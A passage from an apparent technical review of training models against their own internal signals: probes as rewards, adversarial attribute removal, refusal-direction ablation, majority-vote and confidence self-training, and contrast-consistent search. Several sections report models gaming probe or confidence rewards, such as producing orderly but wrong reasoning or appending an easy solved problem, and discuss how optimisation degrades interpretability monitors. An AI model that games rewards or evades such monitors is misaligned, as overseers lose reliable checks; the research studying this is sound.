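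To test the idea, Labunets fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using between 1 and 16 different opening words for the refusals. Each comparison used the first saved version of the model that refused at least 60% of the questions. When the openings were more varied, the activations for refused questions had a higher stable rank, and removing the single refusal direction suppressed fewer refusals.

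This could make a model harder to attack, but it also makes any single vector a worse training target, whether developers freeze or recompute it. Labunets tested only the removal of one vector, so an attack that removes several at once might still succeed.

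## Can a probe supply labels or rewards for the model it reads?

Training can remove, add or preserve a direction in a model's activations. A probe, here a classifier fitted to those activations, can instead supply a label for the model to learn or a score for it to raise. Either way, training changes the activations that the probe reads, so an initially accurate probe may become less accurate.

### Clusters as labels

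DeepCluster runs this loop without any human labels. Caron, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features*, started with an image network with random weights and repeated three steps for 500 passes through ImageNet:

1. Compute features for the central crop of each of the 1.3 million images, compress them to 256 numbers and scale them to length 1.
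2. Group the features with k-means, an algorithm that places a fixed number of centres so that the features lie as close as possible to their nearest centre.
3. Train the network for one pass to predict each image's cluster from randomly cropped and flipped copies of the image.

Even the first clusters contain some information. A classifier trained on the features of a network with random weights can reach 12% accuracy on ImageNet, where guessing gives 0.1%. This is possible because the network's structure gives similar images similar features. Training on the clusters strengthens this signal. As in BYOL, the random crops add information from outside the network. Caron and colleagues also removed colour from the images, because networks trained on raw images used most of their first-layer filters to detect it.

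If training adjusted the features to reduce the k-means error, it could shrink them all to zero and merge the clusters. DeepCluster rules this out because no gradient passes through the clustering step, which has the same protective effect as a stop-gradient. *DDCL* (2026), however, treats the missing gradient as a limitation because the network can't improve the clusters directly.

The labels can still become trivial if clusters empty out until all images share one. Whenever a cluster empties, DeepCluster splits another by placing a new centre very close to that cluster's centre. Very unequal clusters cause a similar problem. If one cluster has 990 images and ten others have one each, a network that always predicts the large cluster is right 99% of the time. DeepCluster samples images so that every cluster appears equally often, which cuts that network's accuracy to 9%. *Converge to Surprise*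 (2026) describes a successor, SwAV, which replaces the periodic k-means step with a balanced assignment that it updates during training.

Taking the labels from another network also helps. *Self-Supervised Learning by Cross-Modal Audio-Video Clustering* (2019) trains one network on audio and another on video, each with labels made by clustering the other's features. No empty clusters appeared in its experiments, probably because a network can't simplify labels that come from another network's features.

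To measure how much DeepCluster's labels changed between passes, Caron and colleagues used normalised mutual information:

$$\text{NMI}(A;B) = \frac{I(A;B)}{\sqrt{H(A)\,H(B)}}$$

Here $I$ is the information that two groupings share and $H$ is the entropy of each. The result is 1 if each grouping determines the other and 0 if they are independent. It does not depend on the cluster numbers, which are arbitrary. If images 1 to 4 fall into the groups {1, 2} and {3, 4} in one pass and {1, 3} and {2, 4} in the next, the result is 0.

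The agreement between cluster assignments in successive passes rose during training but levelled off below 0.8, so many images kept changing cluster. Training still didn't diverge, perhaps because the clusters were small. The best results came from 10,000 clusters, ten times the number of ImageNet classes, and moving an image between two clusters of similar dogs changes little.

Stable labels would have been weak evidence of success, because a collapsed network that puts every image in one cluster has perfectly stable labels. The clusters' growing agreement with ImageNet's human labels, which the training never used, is more convincing.

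### Refitting probes to remove information

Repeated refitting can also delete information. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduces iterative nullspace projection, a method for removing properties such as gender from word vectors. The method trains a linear classifier to predict the property, deletes the direction the classifier uses, and repeats both steps on the edited vectors until no new classifier beats guessing.

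Deleting one direction is often not enough, because the two groups can also differ along others, as in the example of an outdated refusal direction. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of deletion on GloVe, a standard set of word vectors, which reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender from 100% to 49.3%. But a neural network with one hidden layer still predicted gender with 85.0% accuracy. They had expected this, since the method is guaranteed to defeat only linear classifiers. *Shielded Representations* (2023), a follow-up, therefore uses the gradients of a neural classifier to choose what to remove.

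The 35 rounds may also have been unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) removes only the difference between the two group averages, the same kind of vector as a refusal direction, so that both groups have the same average. On the word vectors, this single step hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as the 35 rounds did and disturbed the other relations between words less, although the 35 rounds did better on one test of bias.

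### A classifier trained alongside the network

The word vectors in these experiments change only when the method edits them, so each new classifier has a fixed set of vectors to learn from. In adversarial training, the network and the classifier change together. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a network to read tweets and predict, for example, whether their sentiment was positive. A second classifier, the adversary, learned to predict the author's race from the network's activations. The training reversed the adversary's gradient before it reached the network, so the network learned to make the adversary fail. (The race labels came from an earlier dataset that inferred them from language and location.)

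The adversary's accuracy soon fell to about 50%, which is chance on this balanced data, and was 49.0% after 50 passes. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the network and trained a new classifier with the same design as the adversary on the same data. It reached 56.0% accuracy, and 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training.

They found the same gap with other attributes and with another task, predicting whether a tweet mentioned another user. The table gives the new classifier's accuracy.

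| Task and attribute | Network trained without an adversary | Network trained with one |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training did remove some information, then, but much less than the adversary's score suggested.

The adversary's accuracy was a poor measure of whether the attribute had been removed, because it shows only whether one classifier, with its current weights, can recover the attribute. The network is trained to make that classifier fail. If training moves the difference between the groups to another coordinate, the adversary's accuracy falls to chance even though the activations still contain the information. A new classifier trained on the frozen activations easily detects the difference. The adversary could learn to detect it too, but the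 network keeps changing while the adversary trains.

This lag may be only part of the explanation. Elazar and Goldberg tried resetting the adversary's weights at intervals and letting it train for a while before its gradient reached the network, but neither helped. Using five adversaries at once lowered the new classifier's accuracy on race from 56.0% to 54.8%. With ten, the network couldn't learn its main task.

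A new classifier can also mislead, so it needs testing on new data. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues (2019) repeated the gender and age experiments, but not those on race, and tested the new classifiers on other collections of text. Accuracy mostly fell to about chance, even for networks trained without an adversary. The classifiers had apparently learned patterns peculiar to the original sample. The adversary still fell short, because it trained on that same sample and missed those patterns.

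### Rewarding a model for fewer false claims

Developers have begun to use a probe's score as a reward when training language models. In *Features as Rewards*, the interpretability company Goodfire trained Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, to make fewer false claims in long factual answers. Having a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, check every claim using web search would have cost an estimated $344,000 over the first 300 training steps. Goodfire instead had Gemini label a collection of answers once and trained probes to predict the labels. Computing rewards with the probes cost about $3,800 for the same steps.

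The method uses four probes. One finds the checkable claims in an answer, and another estimates the probability that each claim is false. When that probability is high, the model gets a separate prompt to maintain, retract or correct the claim. A third probe scores retractions, and a fourth scores corrections. The original model also writes two ratings, one for legibility and one for staying on topic, and the reward is the probe's score multiplied by both ratings.

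During training, a frozen copy of the original model processes the trained model's text, and the reward probes read the copy's activations. The trained model can therefore raise its reward only by changing what it writes.

The full system, which generates 32 candidate corrections and picks the best, reduced false claims by 58%. Of this, 10 points came from the model making fewer false claims unaided, 35 from inserting corrections while the model was still writing, which made its later claims more accurate, and 13 from the corrections themselves. The untrained model with the same monitoring and inserted corrections reduced false claims by roughly 31%, so much of the 58% reduction comes from using probes while the model runs rather than from training on them.

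The model made about as many checkable claims per answer after training (63.4) as before (63.6), so it didn't improve by saying less. Scores on ten standard benchmarks barely changed, apart from a two-point drop on a general knowledge test.

Gemini supplied the labels for the probes and also graded the final answers. A consistent mistake by Gemini could therefore raise both the reward and the measured improvement. Goodfire audited the labels by hand to limit this risk.

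The probes also kept working on the model trained against them. When Goodfire used them to choose among corrections, the success rate was about the same whether they read the original model or the trained one. *Features as Rewards* concludes that changing the model's behaviour was far easier than changing its representations, but adds that this might not hold with more training.

### Rewarding a model for seeming correct

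A student project at Stanford got the opposite result. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) used Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine three or four numbers to reach a target. A program can check every answer exactly. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, with the program's check as the reward, then fitted a linear probe to its activations at the end of its reasoning.

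The probe separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.98, meaning that a randomly chosen right answer scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one 98% of the time, where chance is 50%. Yeung and Ramaswamy then continued training with the probe's score as the only reward.

| Training step | Average probe score | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 57% |
| 20 | 0.56 | 58% |
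| 40 | 0.69 | 53% |
| 60 | 0.95 | 39% |
| 99 | 0.99 | 32% |

Accuracy fell by 25 points while the probe's score rose almost to its maximum. A second run started from a model that had not yet had reinforcement learning. It ended with the same high score, and accuracy fell from 30% to 17%. The probe had learned to associate an orderly style of reasoning with right answers, and training made the model's reasoning more orderly but not more correct.

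A probe this accurate can fail because its accuracy describes the answers that the model wrote before the probe became a reward. If training maximises a reward $R$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the original model $\pi_0$, the best possible model is

$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\big(R(y)/\beta\big)$$

Suppose half of the original model's answers are right, and the probe gives them a score of 0.9. Another 48% are wrong and score 0.1, and the remaining 2% are wrong but score 1.0. This probe has an AUROC of 0.96. With $\beta = 0.1$, training raises accuracy from 50% to 90% because it eliminates most of the low-scoring answers. With $\beta = 0.02$, training favours the rare high-scoring mistakes so strongly that accuracy falls to 14%.

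In line with this, the real probe was useful when Yeung and Ramaswamy optimized less strongly for its score. They generated 16 answers per puzzle and kept the one the probe scored highest, which raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0% with no further training.

They also tried multiplying the probe's score by the program's verdict, which kept the reward for any wrong answer at or below 0.1. Accuracy on the first answer was 61.1%, compared with 58.3% for the verdict alone, but the difference was not significant under their stricter test. So the program's check prevented the failure, but the probe added little. *Right Makes Might* (2026) also combines activations with an outside check. It rewards similarity between the hidden states of different answers, but only among correct ones.

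The project is small, with one puzzle, one training algorithm, and one run from each starting point. Yeung and Ramaswamy confirmed the probe's accuracy on a model three times as large but did not repeat the reward experiment there. The project also differs from Goodfire's work in too many ways for a clean comparison. Goodfire used a model about 24 times larger and added ratings of the text to its reward. Its probes always read the original model, whereas Yeung and Ramaswamy's probe read a copy that they updated to the latest checkpoint in every round. A frozen copy might not have helped, though, because it would have processed the same misleading style of text.

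### Gradients through a probe, or only its score

Developers can also put the probe directly into the loss and send gradients through it. Take the probe with weights (1, 0) and an offset of −2, which gives the activation (4, 2) a score $p$ of 0.88, and suppose that it now detects toxic text. The gradient of the score with respect to the activation is

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial h} = p\,(1-p)\,w = (0.105,\ 0)$$

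Lowering the probe's score by gradient descent pushes the first coordinate down, even if the text stays the same. The gradient specifies which change in the activations will lower the score.

A reward gives the model much less information. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the update follows

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

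The training update uses the reward $R(y)$ only as a number, so it contains no derivative of the probe. If two answers get toxicity scores of 0.88 and 0.27, training makes the answer with the lower score more likely. The activations still change, because the same weights produce both the activations and the text. *The Obfuscation Atlas*, a 2026 paper from the research organisation FAR.AI, finds that representations drift during reinforcement learning with or without a penalty from a probe.

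Yeung and Ramaswamy describe their model as having "gradient access" to the probe, but they used only the probe's score. Their result therefore shows that blocking the gradient is not enough to make a probe a safe reward.

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, tried both approaches on Gemma 3 1B. In one experiment, they trained the model on toxic online comments and added a probe's toxicity score to the loss as a penalty, with gradients flowing through the probe. The share of toxic answers rose from 22% to 38% without the penalty and still rose to 35% with it. The probes used in training became slightly less accurate, with an AUROC of 0.94–0.96, compared with 0.97 after training without the penalty.

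In the other experiment, the original model generated five answers to each prompt. It was then trained by direct preference optimization to prefer the answer the probe scored least toxic over the one it scored most toxic. Toxic answers fell from 23% to 14%. The probe kept an AUROC of 0.98, and probes not used in training stayed at 0.94. Selecting the answers with an ordinary text classifier instead cut toxicity further, to 11%, but left the probes not used in training at 0.87. Wehner and Fritz had not expected a probe to preserve detection better than a text classifier. They suggest that the model keeps the features the probe reads because it learns to distinguish answers by their probe scores.

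This is weak evidence that gradients are the riskier option. The two experiments used different data and different training objectives, and each setting ran only once. The toxicity rates come from 100 prompts, so the difference between 38% and 35% is three answers.

The methods also differ in which activations the probe reads and whether anyone refits it.

| Method | What the probe supplies | Activations it reads | Is it refitted? |
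|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCluster | Labels | The current network's, once per pass | Every pass |
| Iterative nullspace projection | Directions to delete | Word vectors, edited each round | Every round |
| Elazar and Goldberg | Reversed gradients | The live network's | Continuously |
| Wehner and Fritz, penalty | Gradients | The live model's | No |
| Wehner and Fritz, preferences | A choice between answers | The original model's | No |
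| *Features as Rewards* | A reward | A frozen copy's | No |
| Yeung and Ramaswamy | A reward | A refreshed copy's | No |

Refitting keeps a probe up to date as the activations change, but Elazar and Goldberg's adversary shows that even continuous refitting doesn't make the probe's score trustworthy. Applying the probe to a frozen copy of the model prevents the activations from drifting away from it, but can't correct mistakes the probe already makes on certain kinds of text.

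### Training or evaluation?

Some researchers think developers should never train on probes and should keep them for checking finished models. Training against interpretability tools has been called "the most forbidden technique", a name Wehner and Fritz credit to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. The main objection, as stated in the opening post of *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, an online discussion of Goodfire's plans, is that optimisation pressure on an interpretability technique eventually degrades it. Developers would then lose a way of detecting bad behaviour, possibly without noticing, because the probe's scores would look better.

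Goodfire has also proposed splitting training updates into meaningful parts and choosing which to apply. A commenter in the discussion replies that this would help only if developers could interpret every part correctly, because otherwise the pressure would shift to the parts they don't understand.

The argument for training on probes is that many desirable behaviours have no practical automatic check, and a probe trained on a few hard-to-obtain labels can provide the training signal for a whole run. Goodfire argues that its set-up avoids the usual danger, that the model learns to evade the probes, because the gradient never passes through them. As evidence, it reports that the probes remain accurate on the trained model.

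In the same discussion, Steven Byrnes offers a more qualified defence based on human compassion. He argues that people have an innate reward that responds to the belief that a friend is happy or suffering, even when the friend is far away. This reward depends on the brain's internal state, yet compassion doesn't usually fade with age, which he takes as evidence that some ways of connecting internal states to rewards are robust. He also thinks other ways would make matters worse, and that nobody yet has a theory that tells them apart. The analogy supports the possibility of a safe design, but it provides little evidence about linear probes on language models.

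Developers can still select for a probe's errors even if they use it only for evaluation. If they train ten models and release the one with the best probe score, they favor models that the probe wrongly scores well. But choosing one model in ten selects for these errors far less strongly than training on the probe's score for hundreds of steps.

Much of the disagreement is about whether training against one probe also makes the others unreliable. If it doesn't, developers can train on some probes and hold out the rest. Wehner and Fritz's held-out probes mostly stayed reliable, which supports this compromise for toxicity in a small model. Developers can also fit a new probe after training, and comparing it with the old one can show whether the old one has become unreliable.

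However, a new probe normally needs new labels, although contrast-consistent search can fit one without them. A text classifier can label thousands of answers for toxicity in minutes. There is no comparably easy way to label whether a model is being honest, and honesty is one of the properties developers would most like to reward using a probe.

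## Is training on a self-computed target circular?

If nobody can label honesty cheaply, it is tempting to let the model supply the labels. The usual objection is that this would be circular. As an argument, the objection has three premises:

1. The target depends only on the model and its inputs.
2. Nothing that depends only on these adds information about the world.
3. Without new information about the world, a model cannot become more correct.

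If all three are true, no self-computed target can correct the model that produces it. But each is false for some methods, and the kind of mistake a method can correct depends on which one is false for it.

### Information from outside

In most methods in use, the target also depends on information from outside the model and its inputs. That information may come from the labels used to compute a refusal direction, the choice of crops for an image model, the worked solution or error message in a teacher's prompt, or the program that checks answers.

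Each source can correct only certain mistakes. Labels on 64 requests help a model separate harmful requests from harmless ones, but they contain no information about how to solve an equation. The sources also provide different amounts of information. A verdict of right or wrong provides at most one bit per answer, while the correct answer to an AIME problem, a whole number from 0 to 999, provides up to ten bits.

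A model can also learn from unlabelled inputs. BYOL's encoder starts with random weights, so nearly everything its features capture about photographs comes from the photographs. Unlabelled questions usually give a language model less information. For example, a question about whether a mushroom is edible doesn't contain the information needed to answer it. Mathematics problems are an exception, because the answer follows from the question and the model may only need to compute it.

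For a loop with no fresh inputs and no outside labels, the second premise is a theorem. According to the data-processing inequality, a target $T$ that depends only on a model $M$ and chance cannot contain more information about the world $W$ than the model does:

$$I(W;T) \le I(W;M)$$

*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar bound for majority votes. A vote over a model's answers can't contain more information about which of them are right than the answers do.

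A model can become more accurate without new information by making better use of what it already has. Suppose it gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and each of two wrong answers 30% of the time. The most common answer in a large enough sample will almost always be right, so training the model toward that answer raises its accuracy from 40% to nearly 100%. If a wrong answer is the most common, the same training lowers accuracy to nearly zero.

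### Refitting a model to its own predictions

Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, analyse a loop whose only outside labels come at the start. They fit a curve to noisy labels, use the curve's values as new labels, fit again, and repeat. The fitting method is kernel regression with a penalty on complicated functions. In suitable coordinates, each fit multiplies component $k$ of the labels by

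$$\frac{d_k}{c + d_k}$$

where $c$ is the strength of the penalty. If the penalty favours smooth curves, $d_k$ is large for smooth patterns and small for jagged ones.

With $c$ still at 0.1, each fit multiplies one smooth component with $d = 1$ by 0.91 and one jagged component with $d = 0.1$ by 0.5. Suppose the truth is entirely smooth, (1, 0), and noise has made the labels (1, 0.5).

| | Smooth part | Jagged part | Squared error |
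|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy labels | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| First fit | 0.91 | 0.25 | 0.071 |
| Second fit | 0.83 | 0.13 | 0.046 |
| Third fit | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.066 |
| Fourth fit | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.101 |

The second fit is better than the first, although it was trained only on the first fit's predictions. The improvement comes from the assumption that the true function is smooth, which each round applies again. If the true function were jagged and the noise smooth, even the first fit would be worse than the labels. By the third fit, little noise is left to remove, and each round mostly shrinks the signal.

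Mobahi and colleagues choose $c$ anew in each round so that the training error equals a set tolerance. As the labels shrink, $c$ has to grow, and after a finite number of rounds the fit becomes zero everywhere. They also ran more than ten rounds with neural networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small photographs. Accuracy on new images rose at first and then fell, as the theory predicts.

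### Sharpening

A language model can also fail to produce the answer to which it assigns the highest probability. Suppose an answer starts with token A with probability 0.6 and with token B with probability 0.4. After A, ten endings are equally likely, so each complete answer has a probability of 0.06. After B, one ending has a probability of 0.9, so that answer has a probability of 0.36. Picking the most likely token at each step selects A and so misses the most likely answer. Ten random samples would include that answer about 99% of the time, and comparing the samples' probabilities would then identify it.

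*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) proposes this gap as one source of the "hidden knowledge" that self-training seems to draw on. The paper uses "sharpening" for any process that shifts a model toward answers it already rates highly. The simplest rating is the log-probability of the complete answer under the original model. Computing this rating for a given answer is easy, but finding the answer with the highest rating can be extremely hard. Once training has raised that answer's probability above one half, picking the most likely token at each step is sure to find it, so a slow search is no longer needed.

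The original model must produce the best answer often enough for sampling to find it. If that answer has a probability of one in a thousand, the model needs about a thousand samples to produce it once. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples must grow at least in proportion to the average of one over this probability. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can avoid this limit, but only under extra assumptions about the models.

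One experiment tested whether a model's rating of its own answers is useful by sampling 50 answers per question from seven models on six tasks and keeping the most probable one. This often beat picking the most probable token at each step. But the theory concerns the answer the model rates highest, which may be wrong, so sharpening improves accuracy only where the model is more confident in correct answers than in wrong ones.

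### Rewarding the majority answer

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, turned majority voting into a training method, test-time reinforcement learning. The model trains on the questions of a test without the official answers:

1. The model writes 64 answers to a question.
2. The most common final answer becomes the label.
3. The program picks 32 of the answers and gives a reward of 1 to those that match the label and 0 to the rest.
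4. GRPO updates the model, which then writes new answers and votes again.

The table gives accuracy before and after training, measured against the official answers.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 46.7% → 83.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 26.9% → 46.7% | 82.3% → 89.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6% → 10.0% | 48.6% → 63.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 0.8% → 0% | 40.8% → 51.0% |

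Trained models could do better than the original model's majority vote because the votes change as the model changes, and practice on one question can help with another. A wrong label can also produce mostly right rewards. If three of eight answers agree on a wrong result and the other five are wrong in different ways, the three are wrongly rewarded, but the five correctly get zero.

Some of the gain may have other causes. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) calls it an open question when label-free training works, and cites evidence that gains can come from test questions that were in the original training data or from rewards unrelated to correctness.

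*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) states that votes are useful only if the majority is right more often than a single answer. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two reasons a vote can be wrong. One is bad luck in sampling. If a model is right 55% of the time on a yes-or-no question, five votes produce the wrong label 41% of the time, and more votes would lower that rate. The other is that the model's most likely answer is wrong. If the model is right only 45% of the time, more votes make the wrong label more likely.

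### Rewarding confidence

A reward can also come from the model's confidence, without any comparison of final answers. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, call their version Intuitor. It rewards "self-certainty", the average KL divergence from a uniform distribution $U$ to the model's next-token distribution:

$$\text{self-certainty} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_{\text{KL}}(U \,\|\, p_i)$$

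With two possible tokens, probabilities of 0.5 each give zero, and 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.51, whichever token is right.

Training Qwen2.5-3B with Intuitor on 7,500 mathematics problems raised its accuracy on MATH-500 from 54.4% to 61.2%. GRPO reached 63.6%, both with the official answers and with majority votes. None of these methods used coding problems in training, but on a code-writing test Intuitor raised accuracy from 9.3% to 15.3%, while GRPO with official answers ended at 8.5%. Before training, the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B mostly produced gibberish in response to chat prompts, so much of its improvement came from learning to reply in the right form.

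Freezing the scorer made training less stable. When the original model supplied the confidence scores, the student learned by about step 100 to append an easy, already-solved problem to its answer. This raised its score, and accuracy collapsed. This did not happen when the current model supplied the scores.

Rewarding the current model's own confidence isn't a lasting solution either. *No Free Lunch* (2025) finds that these rewards help base models early in training but do little for models already trained to follow instructions. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) questions whether the gains from maximising average self-certainty last, and proposes using the signal only selectively.

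### Why the gains stop

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain both the gains and the failures by sharpening. Let $p$ be the probability of the majority answer. If training fully optimises the majority reward with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, then after one round

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose a wrong answer starts with 40% of the probability and the right one with 30%. With $\beta = 1$, the odds in favour of the wrong answer grow about 2.7-fold each round. After three rounds, the wrong answer has 93% of the probability and the right one has 3%. Real training takes smaller steps, but it shifts probability in the same direction as long as the majority answer stays the same.

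In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 problems, one at a time, and rewarded confidence. The model's preferred answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model only became more certain of the answer it already preferred.

The effect on other problems was less predictable. In another experiment, He and colleagues trained on six problems, again one at a time, where the model's most confident answer was usually wrong. The model's answers to two problems it hadn't trained on still went from wrong to right. Training that reinforces an error on one problem can evidently help on another where the model's confidence favors the right answer.

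Training the same model on about 17,000 problems with majority rewards at first worked as well as training it with official answers. Then the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Tuning delayed the collapse to around step 1,000 but did not prevent it. Rewarding the total probability of an answer instead made answers too short, because every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average entropy led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict.

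The model collapsed within 600 steps when trained on 512 or more problems, but not when trained on 128 or fewer. Small sets did not cause collapse even when nearly all of the majority answers were wrong, and a model trained on 32 such problems still improved on two competition tests. He et al. suggest that a small set leads the model to memorise particular answers without changing its general behaviour. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) offers a more specific account, in which updates on different problems reinforce one another along a shared direction. Removing that direction prevented collapse, and restoring it caused collapse again.

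Whether training collapses also depends on the starting model. With majority rewards, the base Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and the base Qwen2.5-1.5B by about step 200. When a 1.5B Qwen model had already been trained on worked reasoning, its rewards stayed more than 80% accurate throughout. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* reports that models with high initial confidence never collapsed, even in much longer runs, so He et al.'s claim that collapse is inevitable seems too strong.

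Some remedies add a second check on the model's answers. *Co-rewarding* (2025) has the model also answer a rephrased version of the question. This kept voting accuracy stable on three Qwen models, whereas accuracy declined sharply with plain majority voting. Rephrasing can expose answers that depend on the wording, but not mistakes the model makes with both wordings. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks answers with an outside tool before the vote, which can keep a common wrong answer from winning.

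A model can also check its own work when checking is easier than solving. He and colleagues tested this on Countdown, the number puzzle that Yeung and Ramaswamy used. The model wrote solutions and judged each one, and its verdicts served as the reward. The verdicts became less reliable around step 200 and then recovered, while the share of correct solutions kept rising. The base model needed the right wording in the checking prompt, but the instruction-tuned version improved from about 60% to over 80% with both wordings tried. Although the verdict comes from the model, it depends on arithmetic the model can do reliably rather than on the model's confidence in the solution.

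### Contrast-consistent search

Another way to avoid labels is to look inside the model for something that behaves like truth. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe on unlabelled yes-or-no questions. Each question $q$ becomes two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" ($x^+$) and "Are cats mammals? No" ($x^-$). The method rescales the activations to remove the average difference between texts that end in "Yes" and "No". It then trains a probe $p$ to minimise

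$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

summed over the questions. The first term is small when the two scores add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second discourages the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, two scores of 0.5 give 0.25, and two scores of 0.9 give 1.45.

Across six models and ten datasets, the probe's answers were on average 4% more accurate than the models' own answers when asked directly. The probe also stayed accurate when the prompts encouraged wrong answers, which made it a promising way to detect dishonesty.

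But scores of 0.1 and 0.9 also give a loss of 0.01, so the loss can't distinguish a probe for truth from a probe for falsehood. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that the ambiguity goes much further. Let $h$ be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, such as whether it has an even number of letters. Set $p(x^+) = h(q)$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h(q)$. The first term of the loss becomes

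$$\big[h(q) - (1 - (1 - h(q)))\big]^2 = 0$$

The second is also zero, because one of the two scores is always 0, so the rule about letters has a perfect loss. For 20 questions there are about a million such rules, all with the same loss. A second theorem extends the result to probes with imperfect scores, using a slightly corrected version of the loss. On any chosen set of questions, both scores can be replaced by 1 minus their value. This changes the probe's answers to those questions but not its loss.

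A real probe is linear and can't express every rule, so the proof doesn't show which rule it will learn. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with film reviews and Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. They added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, which is chance. Many of them instead detected which word had been added, some with 100% accuracy.

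In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of an invented expert called Alice, and the probes learned to predict her opinion. However, the prompts presented her as someone everyone copies, and an instruction-tuned model needed a more emphatic prompt to show the effect as clearly. In a third test, the prompt described Alice's views only in general terms, and nearly half of the probes learned her opinion on the texts where it differed from the truth.

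With ordinary prompts, the probes classified the reviews well, so truth can be the most prominent feature. But nobody could tell from the loss whether a probe had found the truth or Alice's opinion. A few labelled reviews on which Alice was wrong would settle it, but those labels would come from outside the model. Consistency restricts how answers fit together without determining what they are about. Majority voting likewise requires a model's answers to agree with one another but not with the facts.

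### Explaining a model that keeps changing

When the facts in question are about the model itself, the model already contains the information it needs. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained models to explain what influenced their answers. In one task, a multiple-choice question includes a hint such as "Hint: A", and the model has to predict how its answer would change without the hint. They found the correct labels by running the original Qwen3-8B with and without the hint.

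They trained the model on these labels and added a KL penalty to keep its ordinary answers close to the original model's. Its behaviour still drifted somewhat, so some of the labels no longer described it. The trained model's explanations matched its current behaviour 88% of the time and the original behaviour, which the labels described, 78.5% of the time. When the two behaviours differed and an explanation matched one of them, it usually matched the current one. The same pattern appeared in judgements of personal disputes and, more weakly, in refusals.

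A plausible reason is that the model learned to reuse the computation that produces its answers. To test this, Guo, Ruis and colleagues copied activations from one prompt into another and measured how far this shifted the model's answer and its explanation. The two shifts had a correlation of 0.89. A model trained without the KL penalty described the original model better than it described itself, and its correlation was 0.53.

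The effect depends on how well the labels match the model during training. Without the penalty, the model still behaved like the original on about 54% of questions, compared with about 86% with it. In another experiment, the researchers rewrote the labels at every step so that a chosen share matched the model's current behaviour and the rest were random errors. The effect appeared when at least 70% matched, and explanations became poor when 60% or fewer did. The model had drifted far from the original in these runs, so the labels' match with its current behaviour mattered more than its closeness to the original.

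The 70% figure is not a general threshold. Labels from Llama-3.1-8B, a different model, agreed with Qwen's on only 53% of questions. Qwen models trained on Llama's labels explained their own behaviour less accurately, matching it 69% of the time, but they still described themselves better than they described Llama or the original Qwen. An experiment with different learning rates also conflicted with the researchers' account, which they call incomplete.

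A model also learned to answer made-up questions full of nonsense words, without being given any explanations for them. It correctly predicted the effect of removing the hint on these questions 90.5% of the time. A model that had not practised the nonsense questions predicted the first model's behaviour only at chance level. Outdated labels can therefore teach a general skill of self-report, though this was shown only within one narrow format, since each model learned a single task of this kind.

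These results don't show that self-computed targets avoid circularity in general. The original labels came from an experiment on the model, in which someone removed the hint and recorded what changed. A model's ability to predict its own answers also doesn't help it check whether they are true.

### When the training target is also the test

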